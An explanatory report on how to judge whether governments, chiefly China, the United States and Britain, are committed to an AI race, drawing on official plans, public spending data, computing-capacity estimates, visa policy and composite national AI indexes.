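In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented a roadmap to superintelligence. In his roadmap, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts on its own to help people, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu described AGI as only the beginning of this process.

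Wu's roadmap is weak evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. He was speaking for a company that sells cloud computing, and customers who expect superintelligence are likely to buy more of it. The State Council's AI Plus policy, issued to ministries a month before the speech, set targets for the use of AI but none for superintelligence.

The government does influence companies such as Alibaba. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that it does so mainly by making some choices cheaper. Subsidies and public contracts reward firms that use Chinese chips, but the state does not order firms to build particular models. The five-year plan even promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on national projects. Wu's speech is good evidence that Alibaba wants superintelligence and that Beijing lets it say so in public. It would be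 much better evidence of a national goal if the government had adopted his stages in a plan or put an official in charge of reaching them.

Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about the United States if they took OpenAI's founding mission, which is about AGI, as American policy. Foreigners may also assume that a government shares their own profession's preoccupations. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang on people in San Francisco who insist that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips. Wang points out that Beijing had wanted Taiwan for about seventy years before people were talking about AI.

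### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could be harmful whether or not a race was under way. Such language could discourage the slow, open discussion that good rules require, and talk of a winner-takes-all contest could help start a race if none existed.

The RAND example with a shared cost of 2 illustrates the second danger. In that example, a government should hold back only if it is at least 60% confident that its rival will. Suppose a government starts out 70% confident, and its rival's speeches about dominance reduce this to 50%. The government now does better by speeding up, even if the rival was only trying to please voters. The rival sees this and becomes less confident too. If the shared cost were 12, the threshold would be 10%, and the same speeches would not change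 what either government should do. Race rhetoric is therefore most dangerous when governments see the shared danger as only moderately serious.

In official documents, governments use each other's ambitions to justify their own. In its 2017 plan, China's State Council argued that the country had to act because "the world's major developed countries" were already making AI a national strategy. It wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage", but it did not mention overtaking the United States. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, wrote that it took seriously China's ambition "to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade". In 2025 the White House said that other countries, including adversaries, had "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data.

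Each government could also see real progress abroad and might have published much the same plan if nobody had used the word "race", so this sequence does not prove that words caused the competition. In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET studied more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. They found that a growing number presented AI as a competition, but that these made up a shrinking share of all articles about AI. The study ended well before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so it can't show how common such language has become since.

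Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence China is racing to reach superintelligence first, and that Western claims of such a race could help create one. Costigan's reading of the five-year plan supports the first point. The second is harder to test, because if Chinese leaders decided to pursue AGI, they might be reacting to American speeches, American models, or neither.

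Governments also talk about a race for domestic reasons, which makes their statements harder for foreigners to interpret. Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, observes that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China's politics and economy than in America's. If so, official statements may overstate how much American officials believe in a race and understate how much Chinese officials do. Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes using AI across society.

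### Which statements are informative?

Outsiders can learn more from a target if the government could miss it and everyone would know. Britain's promise to multiply its public AI computing capacity by 20 meets this test fairly well, because engineers can measure capacity. China's AI Plus targets of 70% and 90% are weaker than they look. They refer to the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents, but the State Council does not specify whether this means a share of people, companies or devices. Its examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones and cars, so China might reach 90% largely because people replace their old phones.

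The 2017 plan set clearer targets for the size of China's core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The industry had already passed 500 billion by 2023, according to official Chinese figures. But an industry can grow quickly without leading the world, so meeting the 2025 target early is weak evidence that China will become the main centre of AI innovation.

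The headline targets of China's current five-year plan suggest which failures Beijing would take most seriously. The EUCLERA translation lists 20 indicators. Eight are binding, which in Chinese planning means that officials must meet them, and these cover schooling, pollution, energy, forests and grain. The other 12 are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects them to be met but relies largely on the market. None of the 20 measures AI directly. The closest is the digital economy's core industries' share of national output, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. That target is anticipatory, as is the target for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year. Research spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, so its growth could slow somewhat and still meet the target.

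Precise targets can also mislead, because officials may meet them without serving their purpose. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. The new plan is meant to stop this by giving central planners more say over where to build. A foreign analyst who counted the data centres could have mistaken local waste for a national drive to lead in AI.

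A goal is more credible if it survives a change of government, and the American goal of leading in AI has survived two. Trump signed an order on "Maintaining American Leadership" in AI in 2019, Joe Biden issued a memorandum on advancing that leadership in 2024, and Trump made dominance the goal after he returned to office. But one of his first acts on returning, as Arbel and Tokson recount, was to rescind Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. A foreign government could reasonably expect the next president to want American leadership too, but it would have much less idea how that president would regulate AI.

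Britain kept its goal of AI leadership through a change of government, although its plans for reaching it changed. A Conservative government promised in 2021 to make the country an "AI superpower". Labour kept that ambition when it took power in 2024 but cancelled a large supercomputer project in Edinburgh, which it revived the following year. Continuity is harder to judge in China because Xi Jinping has been in charge throughout the period covered by all three documents. They show that one leadership has kept its interest in AI for nearly a decade, but not that a successor would.

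Analysts can also compare what a government tells its own officials with what it tells foreigners. The Chinese five-year plan contains both kinds of message. Its chapters on domestic technology call for victory in a "battle" for key technologies, while its passages on cooperation promise an open AI ecosystem based on "equal rights" and "mutual trust". In the American plan, which allies can read, the White House offers to export American AI to every country willing to join its "AI alliance", but also recommends using tariffs and trade rules against partners that undercut its export controls.

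A government can send mixed messages without lying, since it can compete over chips while cooperating on safety standards. When its statements conflict, its instructions to ministries are usually better evidence of its aims than its speeches to foreigners, because officials have to act on the instructions. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production would have worried American officials much less if they had been able to read his orders to the factories.

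## Public money, computing capacity and other counts of commitment

A government usually gives up more by spending money than by making a speech, so analysts count public contracts, state investment funds, computing clusters, power plants and researchers as signs of how badly a country wants to lead in AI. But many of these counts measure capability rather than commitment.

### Public contracts and grants

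Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) has searched official American and European records for AI-related awards. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the American total for 2013–2024 at about $20.4 billion. This consisted of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in *other transaction agreements*, which free agencies from many of the normal purchasing rules.

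Most of this money has no obvious connection to a race. In 2024 the health department and the National Science Foundation supplied nearly 80% of the grant money. The total treats a grant for finding tumours with AI the same as one for building a better language model. It also leaves out classified contracts and probably misses support that officials do not label as AI, such as subsidies for chip factories.

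For Europe, Stanford HAI could count only contracts, because grant records there are patchy. Contracts came to $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The fair comparison is therefore with America's $3.9 billion in contracts, rather than the $20.4 billion that includes grants. The table divides each country's total by its approximate 2024 population and by its 2024 GDP. These were 340 million people and $29.2 trillion for the United States, 69 million and $3.6 trillion for Britain, 84 million and $4.7 trillion for Germany, and 69 million and $3.2 trillion for France.

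| | Total, 2013–2024 | Per person | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, contracts** | $3.9 billion | $12 | 0.013% |
| **Britain, contracts** | $1.6 billion | $23 | 0.044% |
| **Germany, contracts** | $505 million | $6 | 0.011% |
| **France, contracts** | $320 million | $5 | 0.010% |
| **United States, all awards** | $20.4 billion | $60 | 0.070% |

The United States is first in dollars, but Britain is first per person and as a share of GDP. If American grants are counted too, the United States leads on those two measures as well, but this comparison leaves out British grants. Britain would lead again per person if its grants over the 12 years exceeded about $2.6 billion, and as a share of GDP if they exceeded about $0.9 billion.

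Britain's figure may also be too high. Many European agencies sign framework agreements, which set a maximum for several years of purchases, and the records show that maximum rather than what the agency paid. The American figures show money that agencies had legally committed. If British agencies spent half of their maximum, the two countries' figures per person would be equal.

The ranking also depends on the year. In 2024, Germany awarded $207 million in contracts, about 40% of its total for the period. That was about $2.50 per person, compared with $2 in the United States. A single large agreement could produce such a jump, so one year of high spending is weak evidence that a government's priorities have changed.

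Total dollars spent are the better guide to whether a country can build at the frontier, because a rack of AI chips costs about the same in Britain as in the United States. Spending as a share of GDP is a closer measure of commitment, because it shows how much a country gave up relative to its resources.

Stanford HAI compares the $20.4 billion in public awards, a total for 12 years, with $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 alone. Because the periods differ, the resulting ratio of 14 to 1 understates the annual gap. Using the average year of public awards gives 168 to 1, which overstates the gap because public awards grew quickly. The fairest of the three comparisons uses the 2024 awards of about $5.9 billion and gives 49 to 1, though the years still do not match.

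### Chinese state money and investment funds

Stanford HAI's spending data do not cover China, and most figures for Chinese state spending come from announcements. Announced money is what officials say they intend to spend. Committed money is what they have put in a budget or a signed contract, and spent money has left the treasury. A government can announce $10 billion, commit $6 billion of it and spend $2 billion, and the press may report any of the three figures as its "investment in AI".

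*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the computing plan of China's industry ministry involves $532 billion in investment over five years. This money has been announced, not spent, and companies would probably supply much of it. An earlier programme, East Data, West Compute, gives some idea of how much. It encourages companies to put data centres in China's west, where energy is plentiful. Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, reports in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* that the programme received about $28 billion in total, of which $6.1 billion, or about 22%, was public money. If the same share applied to the new plan, the state would pay about $116 billion, or $23 billion a year.

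Much of China's public investment passes through *guidance funds*, which provinces, cities and ministries set up to invest in favoured industries. A fund usually announces a target and then tries to raise the money, often from state companies and banks. Researchers at CSET found that by early 2020 guidance funds across all industries had raised about 4.8 trillion yuan of a targeted 11 trillion, so adding up the targets would give more than twice the amount raised. A fund may also take years to invest the money it has raised.

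Adding funds together can also count the same money twice. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, and a national AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Nearly all of the AI fund's money came from the chip fund, so a combined total of 404 billion yuan would count that money twice. American figures can have the same problem. In August 2025, the US government paid for a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company.

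A state fund also hopes to get its money back. If it buys shares for $1 billion and later sells them for $900 million, it has given up $100 million plus whatever it could have earned by using the money elsewhere. A $1 billion grant is a much larger sacrifice, although both appear as $1 billion in a list of announcements.

Any estimate of Chinese state spending on AI therefore has to be a wide range. CSET researchers put public spending on AI research at a few billion dollars in 2018. If data centres count as well, the calculation from the computing plan gives $23 billion a year. A plausible range is perhaps $5 billion to $25 billion a year, but the upper part depends on a plan that China may not carry out. America's $5.9 billion in 2024 falls near the bottom of this range, but it is mostly research money, so the comparison does not show that Beijing is trying harder.

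### Defence budgets

Military spending is possible evidence of a race, since armed forces buy things with rivals in mind. According to Stanford HAI, the Defense Department accounted for 73% of the $4.6 billion that American agencies awarded through AI contracts and other transaction agreements between 2013 and 2024. In 2024 the department awarded about $600 million.

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2024, three times what the purchasing records show. The difference may reflect classified work, the department's own staff, and projects whose contracts do not mention AI. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes the drones and boats as well as the software that steers them. Much of the apparent sevenfold increase in two years comes from this change of category. Both figures are requests, which Congress can change.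 China publishes a total for defence but no figure for military AI, so nobody can make the same comparison for China.

A large military AI budget does not show that a government wants to build the most capable models. An army that buys thousands of drones, for example, is competing to use AI rather than to develop it.

### A count of sovereign AI projects

Many smaller states describe their spending as a pursuit of *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that they control themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists such projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three main conditions for including a project:

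- The government must have signed or published something formal, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and must also contribute something material, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. Praise from a minister is not enough.
- The project must have an explicit aim of strengthening the country's security, economy or culture through its own AI capacity.
- It must create or give access to computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. If the budget is public, the government's part must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data.

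Projects must also date from December 2022 or later, just after the release of ChatGPT, though older facilities count if they have had an AI upgrade since. Computing hardware must be in the country or its region. CNAS excludes ordinary purchases of commercial AI services and regulations that come with no investment. When a government doesn't disclose a budget, CNAS judges by the size of the hardware or model, because a strict budget test would penalize secretive governments.

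These rules exclude many announcements with little commitment behind them, but not all. A project can enter the index with only a formal agreement and no supplier. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* cautions that its funding totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent.

By June 2026 the index had 185 projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. A count of computing clusters gives a very different ranking. Stanford HAI, using data from Epoch AI, found 44 state-backed clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025 and only three in the Middle East and North Africa. Europe has backed many modest clusters, while the Emirates have put very large sums into a few projects.

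Even an accurate budget may be a poor guide to what a country gets. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a disclosed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At $50,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost $200 million, so most of the budget must be for other things or for chips still to come. A project may also be a small part of a larger programme. CNAS lists a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, and warns that the $78 million figure for the wider partnership is not the project's budget.

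Most of these governments are not trying to overtake the United States. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A country that builds its own data centre no longer needs an American cloud company, but it still needs American chips, and the US government could block their export. Its spending is good evidence that it wants more control over the AI it uses, but weak evidence that it wants to lead.

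### Computing capacity

China had 85 state-backed computing clusters in 2025, the most of any country or region in Stanford HAI's data, compared with 41 in North America. But this count gives a small university machine the same weight as a giant training site and leaves out private clusters, which hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

To compare computing capacity, researchers have to estimate what is inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, did this for one of China's largest AI sites, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Writing for Epoch AI, they used satellite images to measure the size and number of the cooling units, then estimated how much heat each building could shed and therefore how much power its computers could use. The site's northern zone has nearly the same buildings as the other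 two zones but far fewer cooling towers, so it probably holds few powerful AI chips, and counting only buildings would overestimate the site's capacity.

Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together, these chips have the capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

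The 90% confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

China can build larger data centres than Horinger. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Horinger was using about 170 megawatts, roughly a sixth of that capacity.

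The estimated American lead over China in computing depends heavily on what analysts measure. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates the electrical capacity of all data centres, including those that do ordinary computing, and notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites figures from Epoch AI and RAND for AI computing alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the output of each country's leading chip designer.

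| What is compared | American figure divided by Chinese |
|---|---|
| **Electrical capacity of all data centres** (56 and 24 gigawatts) | 2.3 |
| **Total AI computing power** (70% and 15% of the world's) | about 5 |
| **High-performance AI clusters** | up to 10 |
| **Colossus 2 and Horinger** | about 14 |
| **Computing power of the chips that Nvidia and Huawei produce** | about 25 |

None of these figures is wrong, but each measures something different. Electricity figures overstate China's position because its chips do less computing per watt. Comparing chipmakers overstates the United States' position, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei is not China's only source of chips. The range of five to ten is the most useful for comparing how much AI computing each country has, though the estimates behind it are from 2025.

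Official Chinese figures are hard to compare with any of these. They are in exaflops (billion billion calculations a second), but a chip can do more calculations a second when the numbers are less precise. Tao gives China's official total in June 2025 as 788 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 2025 target for East Data, West Compute as 300 exaflops with 32-bit numbers. Horinger can do 160 exaflops with 8-bit numbers but only about half as many with 16-bit ones. Comparing figures without checking the precision could therefore make a country's computing capacity look twice as large as it is.

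Calculations per second also don't measure memory or the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

A country may also leave its computers idle. According to CSET's translation of a Chinese policy document, the industry ministry wants to reduce overcapacity in data centres. Computers that are in use may be doing work unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to other companies and other uses, so a national total overstates how much effort goes into frontier models.

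### Why training compute is a weak proxy

Some analysts instead look at *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model. This seems closer to a race for the best model, but it has become a poor guide to which model is best. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied an article by the company's co-founder and chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

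Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present models in about 11 months without adding a chip, provided that it learned the new methods as soon as they appeared. The leader would have better models by then, but the country would be less than a year behind.

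The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the 7% figure for Horinger. At 30% of its top speed, the site could do 10²⁶ calculations in about 24 days with 8-bit numbers, or 48 days with 16-bit numbers. It therefore has enough computing power for a training run as large as those behind most of the year's Claude models. Satellite images do not show whether Huawei or its customers have the methods to use that power equally well.

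But the final training run uses only a small part of the computing power a lab needs. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost roughly $90 million, about 1% of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest paid for things such as experiments, other models and answering customers' questions. So total computing power still matters for leadership, even though the amount used to train any one model is a weak guide to who leads.

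*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that frontier models trained with so little compute are a problem for most proposals for governments to limit AI by watching the largest clusters. A state could sign an agreement, keep to the limit on its monitored clusters and train a dangerous model on an unmonitored one. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" Claude models may not include the most capable ones, which could have used more compute.

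Kaplan considers another measure, *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. But it leaves out the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and companies rarely publish their loss figures. Outsiders comparing countries will probably have to keep estimating computing power.

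### Electricity

China has a clear advantage over the United States in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast power build-out, including floating wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building, that could help China narrow the gap in AI.

But China would have built most of this without AI, because its factories, cars and homes need the power too. If the 315 gigawatts of solar panels it added in 2025 produce a seventh of their maximum on average, they supply about 45 gigawatts, almost twice what all the country's data centres together could use. A shortage of electricity will not soon limit China's AI, but its power supply is a poor measure of how much Beijing wants to lead.

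The same step would be more informative in a country where power is scarce. American developers often wait years for a connection to the grid. In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres and speed up their permits. Stanford HAI's spending figures would not capture this help, because the government offered land and faster permits rather than money.

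A gigawatt also supports more computing as chips improve. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year, while computing per watt rose by 34% a year. At that rate, the same power supports 2.4 times as much computing after three years. If two countries started with the same capacity, one that doubled its data-centre power over that time but kept using old chips would have less computing capacity than one that added no power but replaced all its chips.

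### Researchers and visas

Talent is harder to count than money. Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki to track how many leading AI authors and inventors move into and out of each region. The United States still attracts the most, but its lead is shrinking quickly, while India is moving from losing such people to gaining them. Fewer researchers and inventors are now moving in either direction, so a fall in arrivals may mean that they have better jobs at home, not that a country has become less welcoming. The data also can't show whom a researcher works for, since an engineer in Bangalore may be building models for a company in California.

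Visa policy is a better test of what a government will give up for AI. Visas cost the treasury almost nothing, but admitting foreign workers can anger voters, so a government that admits them for the sake of AI takes a political risk. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use. This suggests that the administration cared more about limiting immigration than about losing some of these engineers, or expected companies to pay the fee for the best ones.

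The following month China introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. Many Chinese internet users complained because young people in China were already struggling to find work. Beijing accepted some unpopularity, but the visa covers all of science and technology, so it is at most indirect evidence of its commitment to AI. The visa also doesn't guarantee that graduates will come.

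### When private spending counts

Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter was about half of what the American government awarded for AI in 12 years. A government whose companies spend this much has little need to spend its own money, so a small public budget is weak evidence that it lacks commitment. The companies' spending is not evidence of government commitment either, because investors may expect a profit whatever the government wants.

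Private spending is evidence of a government's commitment only to the extent that the government caused it and accepted a cost to do so. That cost can be much smaller than the amount spent. For example, if a government guarantees a $10 billion loan for a data centre, the chance of default is 5%, and the government could recover half of the money after a default, the guarantee costs it $250 million on average. Only that $250 million should count as the government's commitment, even if the data centre would not exist without the guarantee.

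Stargate is a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, but the money came from private investors and from MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. Counting all of Stargate as American state commitment would credit the US government with their money. Under the CNAS rules, a president's endorsement would not be enough to count the project at all.

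State commitment is harder to judge when a project mixes public and private contributions. SK Telecom led the development of the large language model A.X K1 under a South Korean government programme. The government gave grants, but the company bought its own chips. CNAS includes the project without listing an amount, which is more accurate than assigning the whole cost to either side. At Horinger, Huawei owns the chips, but villages were cleared for the data centres. Local governments control the supply of building land in China, so the land was probably a public contribution, while the $6.4 billion reflects Huawei's commitment more than the state's.

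Public and private spending are also hard to tell apart while AI is booming, because governments and investors want the same data centres. If a crash drove investors away and a government kept the clusters running at its own expense, that would be much stronger evidence of commitment than its spending during the boom.

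## International rankings of national AI effort

Several organizations rank countries by combining dozens of such counts into a single score. Governments like to quote these rankings. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt's communications minister took the country's rise in one as proof that its efforts were working. But a ranking that mostly reflects research, chips and private investment is weak evidence of how much a government would sacrifice to lead in AI.

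### How to build a composite index

A *composite index* combines many separate measurements, called indicators, into one number. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a good example because its whole method is published (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). The 2024 edition covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators, sorted into eight groups called pillars.

The builders first choose indicators that have data for most of the countries. Stanford considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. The builders then fill any remaining gaps. Stanford gives a country with no figure the median of all countries, which raises a weak country's score and lowers a strong one's.

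Next they put everything on one scale, since they cannot add dollars to patents. Stanford uses the formula

score = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure).

In 2023, American AI companies received $67.2 billion in private investment and Chinese ones $7.8 billion. On an index that scales investment from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, the United States would score 100 and China about 12, assuming the lowest country received almost nothing. If American investment then doubled and Chinese investment stayed the same, China's score would fall to about 6. A country's score can therefore drop even though it is doing just as much as before.

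Finally, the builders give each indicator and pillar a weight and add up the weighted scores. At Stanford, four senior members of the team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Research and development got 10, the economy 8, and infrastructure 6. Policy and governance got 4, which is 11.4% of the total weight.

The choice of weights can decide who wins. Suppose an index has only two components.

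| | Government strategy | Commercial activity | Total with equal weights | Total if strategy counts for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 90 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| **Country B** | 50 | 80 | 65 | 60 |

Country B leads with equal weights, but country A overtakes it once strategy counts for more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the total, even though neither country has done anything differently. No weight is correct for every purpose, because an investor and a foreign ministry want to know different things.

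### What the main rankings measure

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indexes into those that measure development and adoption, those that measure governance and ethics, and a few that do both. None of the three best-known indexes is designed to measure how strongly a government wants to lead in AI.

| | Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Global AI Index | Government AI Readiness Index |
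|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | AI activity in the country | investment, innovation and use | the government's ability to use AI for public benefit |
| **Countries** | 36 | 93 | 195 |
| **Signs of government effort** | a national strategy, AI laws, mentions in parliament | planned spending and strategies | policy vision, resources, international cooperation |
| **Latest top five** | United States, China, India, South Korea, Britain | United States, China, Singapore, Britain, South Korea | United States, France, Britain, Netherlands, South Korea |

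Stanford's latest ranking, which uses data for 2024, gives the United States a score of 78.6, China 36.95 and India 21.59 (Republic World, 2025). *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a streamlined set of indicators for this release, so the new scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 paper.

The Global AI Index began at Tortoise Media and now belongs to the British newspaper The Observer. According to Taiwan News, it uses 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources, grouped into three pillars and seven sub-pillars. The government strategy sub-pillar "gauges the depth of commitment from national governments", according to Cesareo and White's *Global AI Index*. This is the closest any of the three indexes comes to measuring commitment. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* describes it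 as a measure of planned spending, and governments often spend less than they plan.

Oxford Insights, a consultancy that works with governments, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), groups 69 indicators into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Under the policy capacity pillar, a government has to show "clear commitment" to its AI policy by assigning resources to it. The published scores are consistent with a weight of 10% for this pillar, 25% each for AI infrastructure and for the development and diffusion of AI, 15% each for governance and public-sector adoption, and 10% for resilience.

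If the six pillars were weighted equally, Denmark would rise from 11th to fifth and China would fall from eighth to 12th. The countries from fourth to eighth place are less than one point apart.

### Why the same country gets different ranks

The indexes all rank the United States first but differ on most other positions. The ranks below fourth place in the Stanford index come from AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*.

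| | Stanford | Global AI Index | Oxford Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **China** | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **India** | 3 | below 16 | 27 |
| **Britain** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Singapore** | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| **United Arab Emirates** | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| **France** | below 10 | 6 | 2 |

China's low rank in the Oxford Insights index is mainly due to its score for public-sector adoption, which is 49 compared with 97 for second-placed France. This difference puts China 7.2 points behind France, but its total score is just 4.5 points lower because it outscores France on policy capacity, infrastructure, governance, and development and diffusion. If China's adoption score were 80, it would rank second.

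Iida and colleagues think China's rank probably understates its real position. Outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI, and Chinese technology runs largely on Chinese platforms. The low score may mean that Chinese agencies use little AI, or that foreign researchers could not find out how much they use.

India does well in Stanford's tool partly because the main ranking uses national totals. In the 2023 data, India was first in citations of AI conference papers and second in AI projects on the software site GitHub. A very large country can achieve both with modest activity per person. Luxembourg led Stanford's separate per-person ranking that year, followed by Singapore and the United States. Telecomlive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* attributes India's 27th place in the Oxford Insights index to middling governance, regulation and public-sector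 capability. India's policy capacity score in that index is 96, higher than America's, but that pillar has little weight in the overall score.

Indexes that rank the United States first and China second can still disagree about the size of the American lead. A Chinese state research institute, working with Peking University, publishes an index that compares 46 countries on 41 detailed indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that this index put the American lead at 22.0 points for 2023, 20.0 for 2024 and 18.0 for 2025. Stanford's index put the 2024 lead at 41.7 points, more than twice the Chinese figure.

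The results differ partly because the indexes count different things. The Chinese institute makes international cooperation one of its five main dimensions. It found that the gap shrank by more than ten points on each of several indicators, including AI patents per person and open-source activity. The American lead in venture capital grew, and in Stanford's 2024 method, investment and newly funded companies make up about 15% of the total, more than the whole policy pillar. Stanford's education pillar also counts only degree courses taught in English. National bias does not fully explain the difference, since the Chinese institute has ranked the United States first in all seven years of its index.

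### Counting documents as effort

Stanford's 2024 method gives every country with a national AI strategy the same 4.4 points out of 100, whether the strategy is a slogan or a funded programme. In the ranking for 2023, 4.4 points was almost the entire gap between the United Arab Emirates in fifth place and Singapore in tenth.

The other policy indicators have a similar problem. Stanford counts AI laws without distinguishing those that fund data centres from those that restrict what companies may build. It also counts how often legislators mention AI, whether they are calling for a moratorium or a national champion. Britain had the most mentions in 2023.

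Australia, Britain, Egypt and Serbia share first place for policy capacity in the Oxford Insights ranking, with perfect scores of 100, though Egypt is 52nd overall. The United States, China and Chile each score 92.5, while Switzerland scores 39, less than Cuba. Few people would conclude from these scores that Egypt is trying harder than China to lead in AI. Egypt published the second edition of its strategy in early 2025, and an up-to-date strategy costs much less to produce than a chip factory.

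Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the same index, partly because of its new AI strategy, according to Iida and colleagues. A strategy can be useful to a small country that wants to use AI well, but Iida and colleagues also observe that many places with written government plans still lack money for AI. An index that counted strategies only if they had a budget would measure commitment better, though many governments do not publish the budget figures it would need.

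### Mixing capability with commitment

A country with large technology companies will rank highly even if its government does very little. If the United States scored zero instead of 92.5 for policy capacity in the Oxford Insights ranking, it would still score 79.1 overall and rank second in the world, behind France. A poor country whose government made great sacrifices for AI could still rank far below it.

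The Global AI Index's investment pillar, which Quantum Zeitgeist describes as a gauge of commitment, combines government strategy with the commercial ecosystem. But private investment counts as government commitment only if the government gave something up to attract it. WITSA, a technology industry association with its own index of AI ecosystems, finds that the pillar covering investment and the formation of AI companies tracks a country's total score more closely than any other pillar. If the same is true of other indexes, a high rank often indicates a healthy start-up scene.

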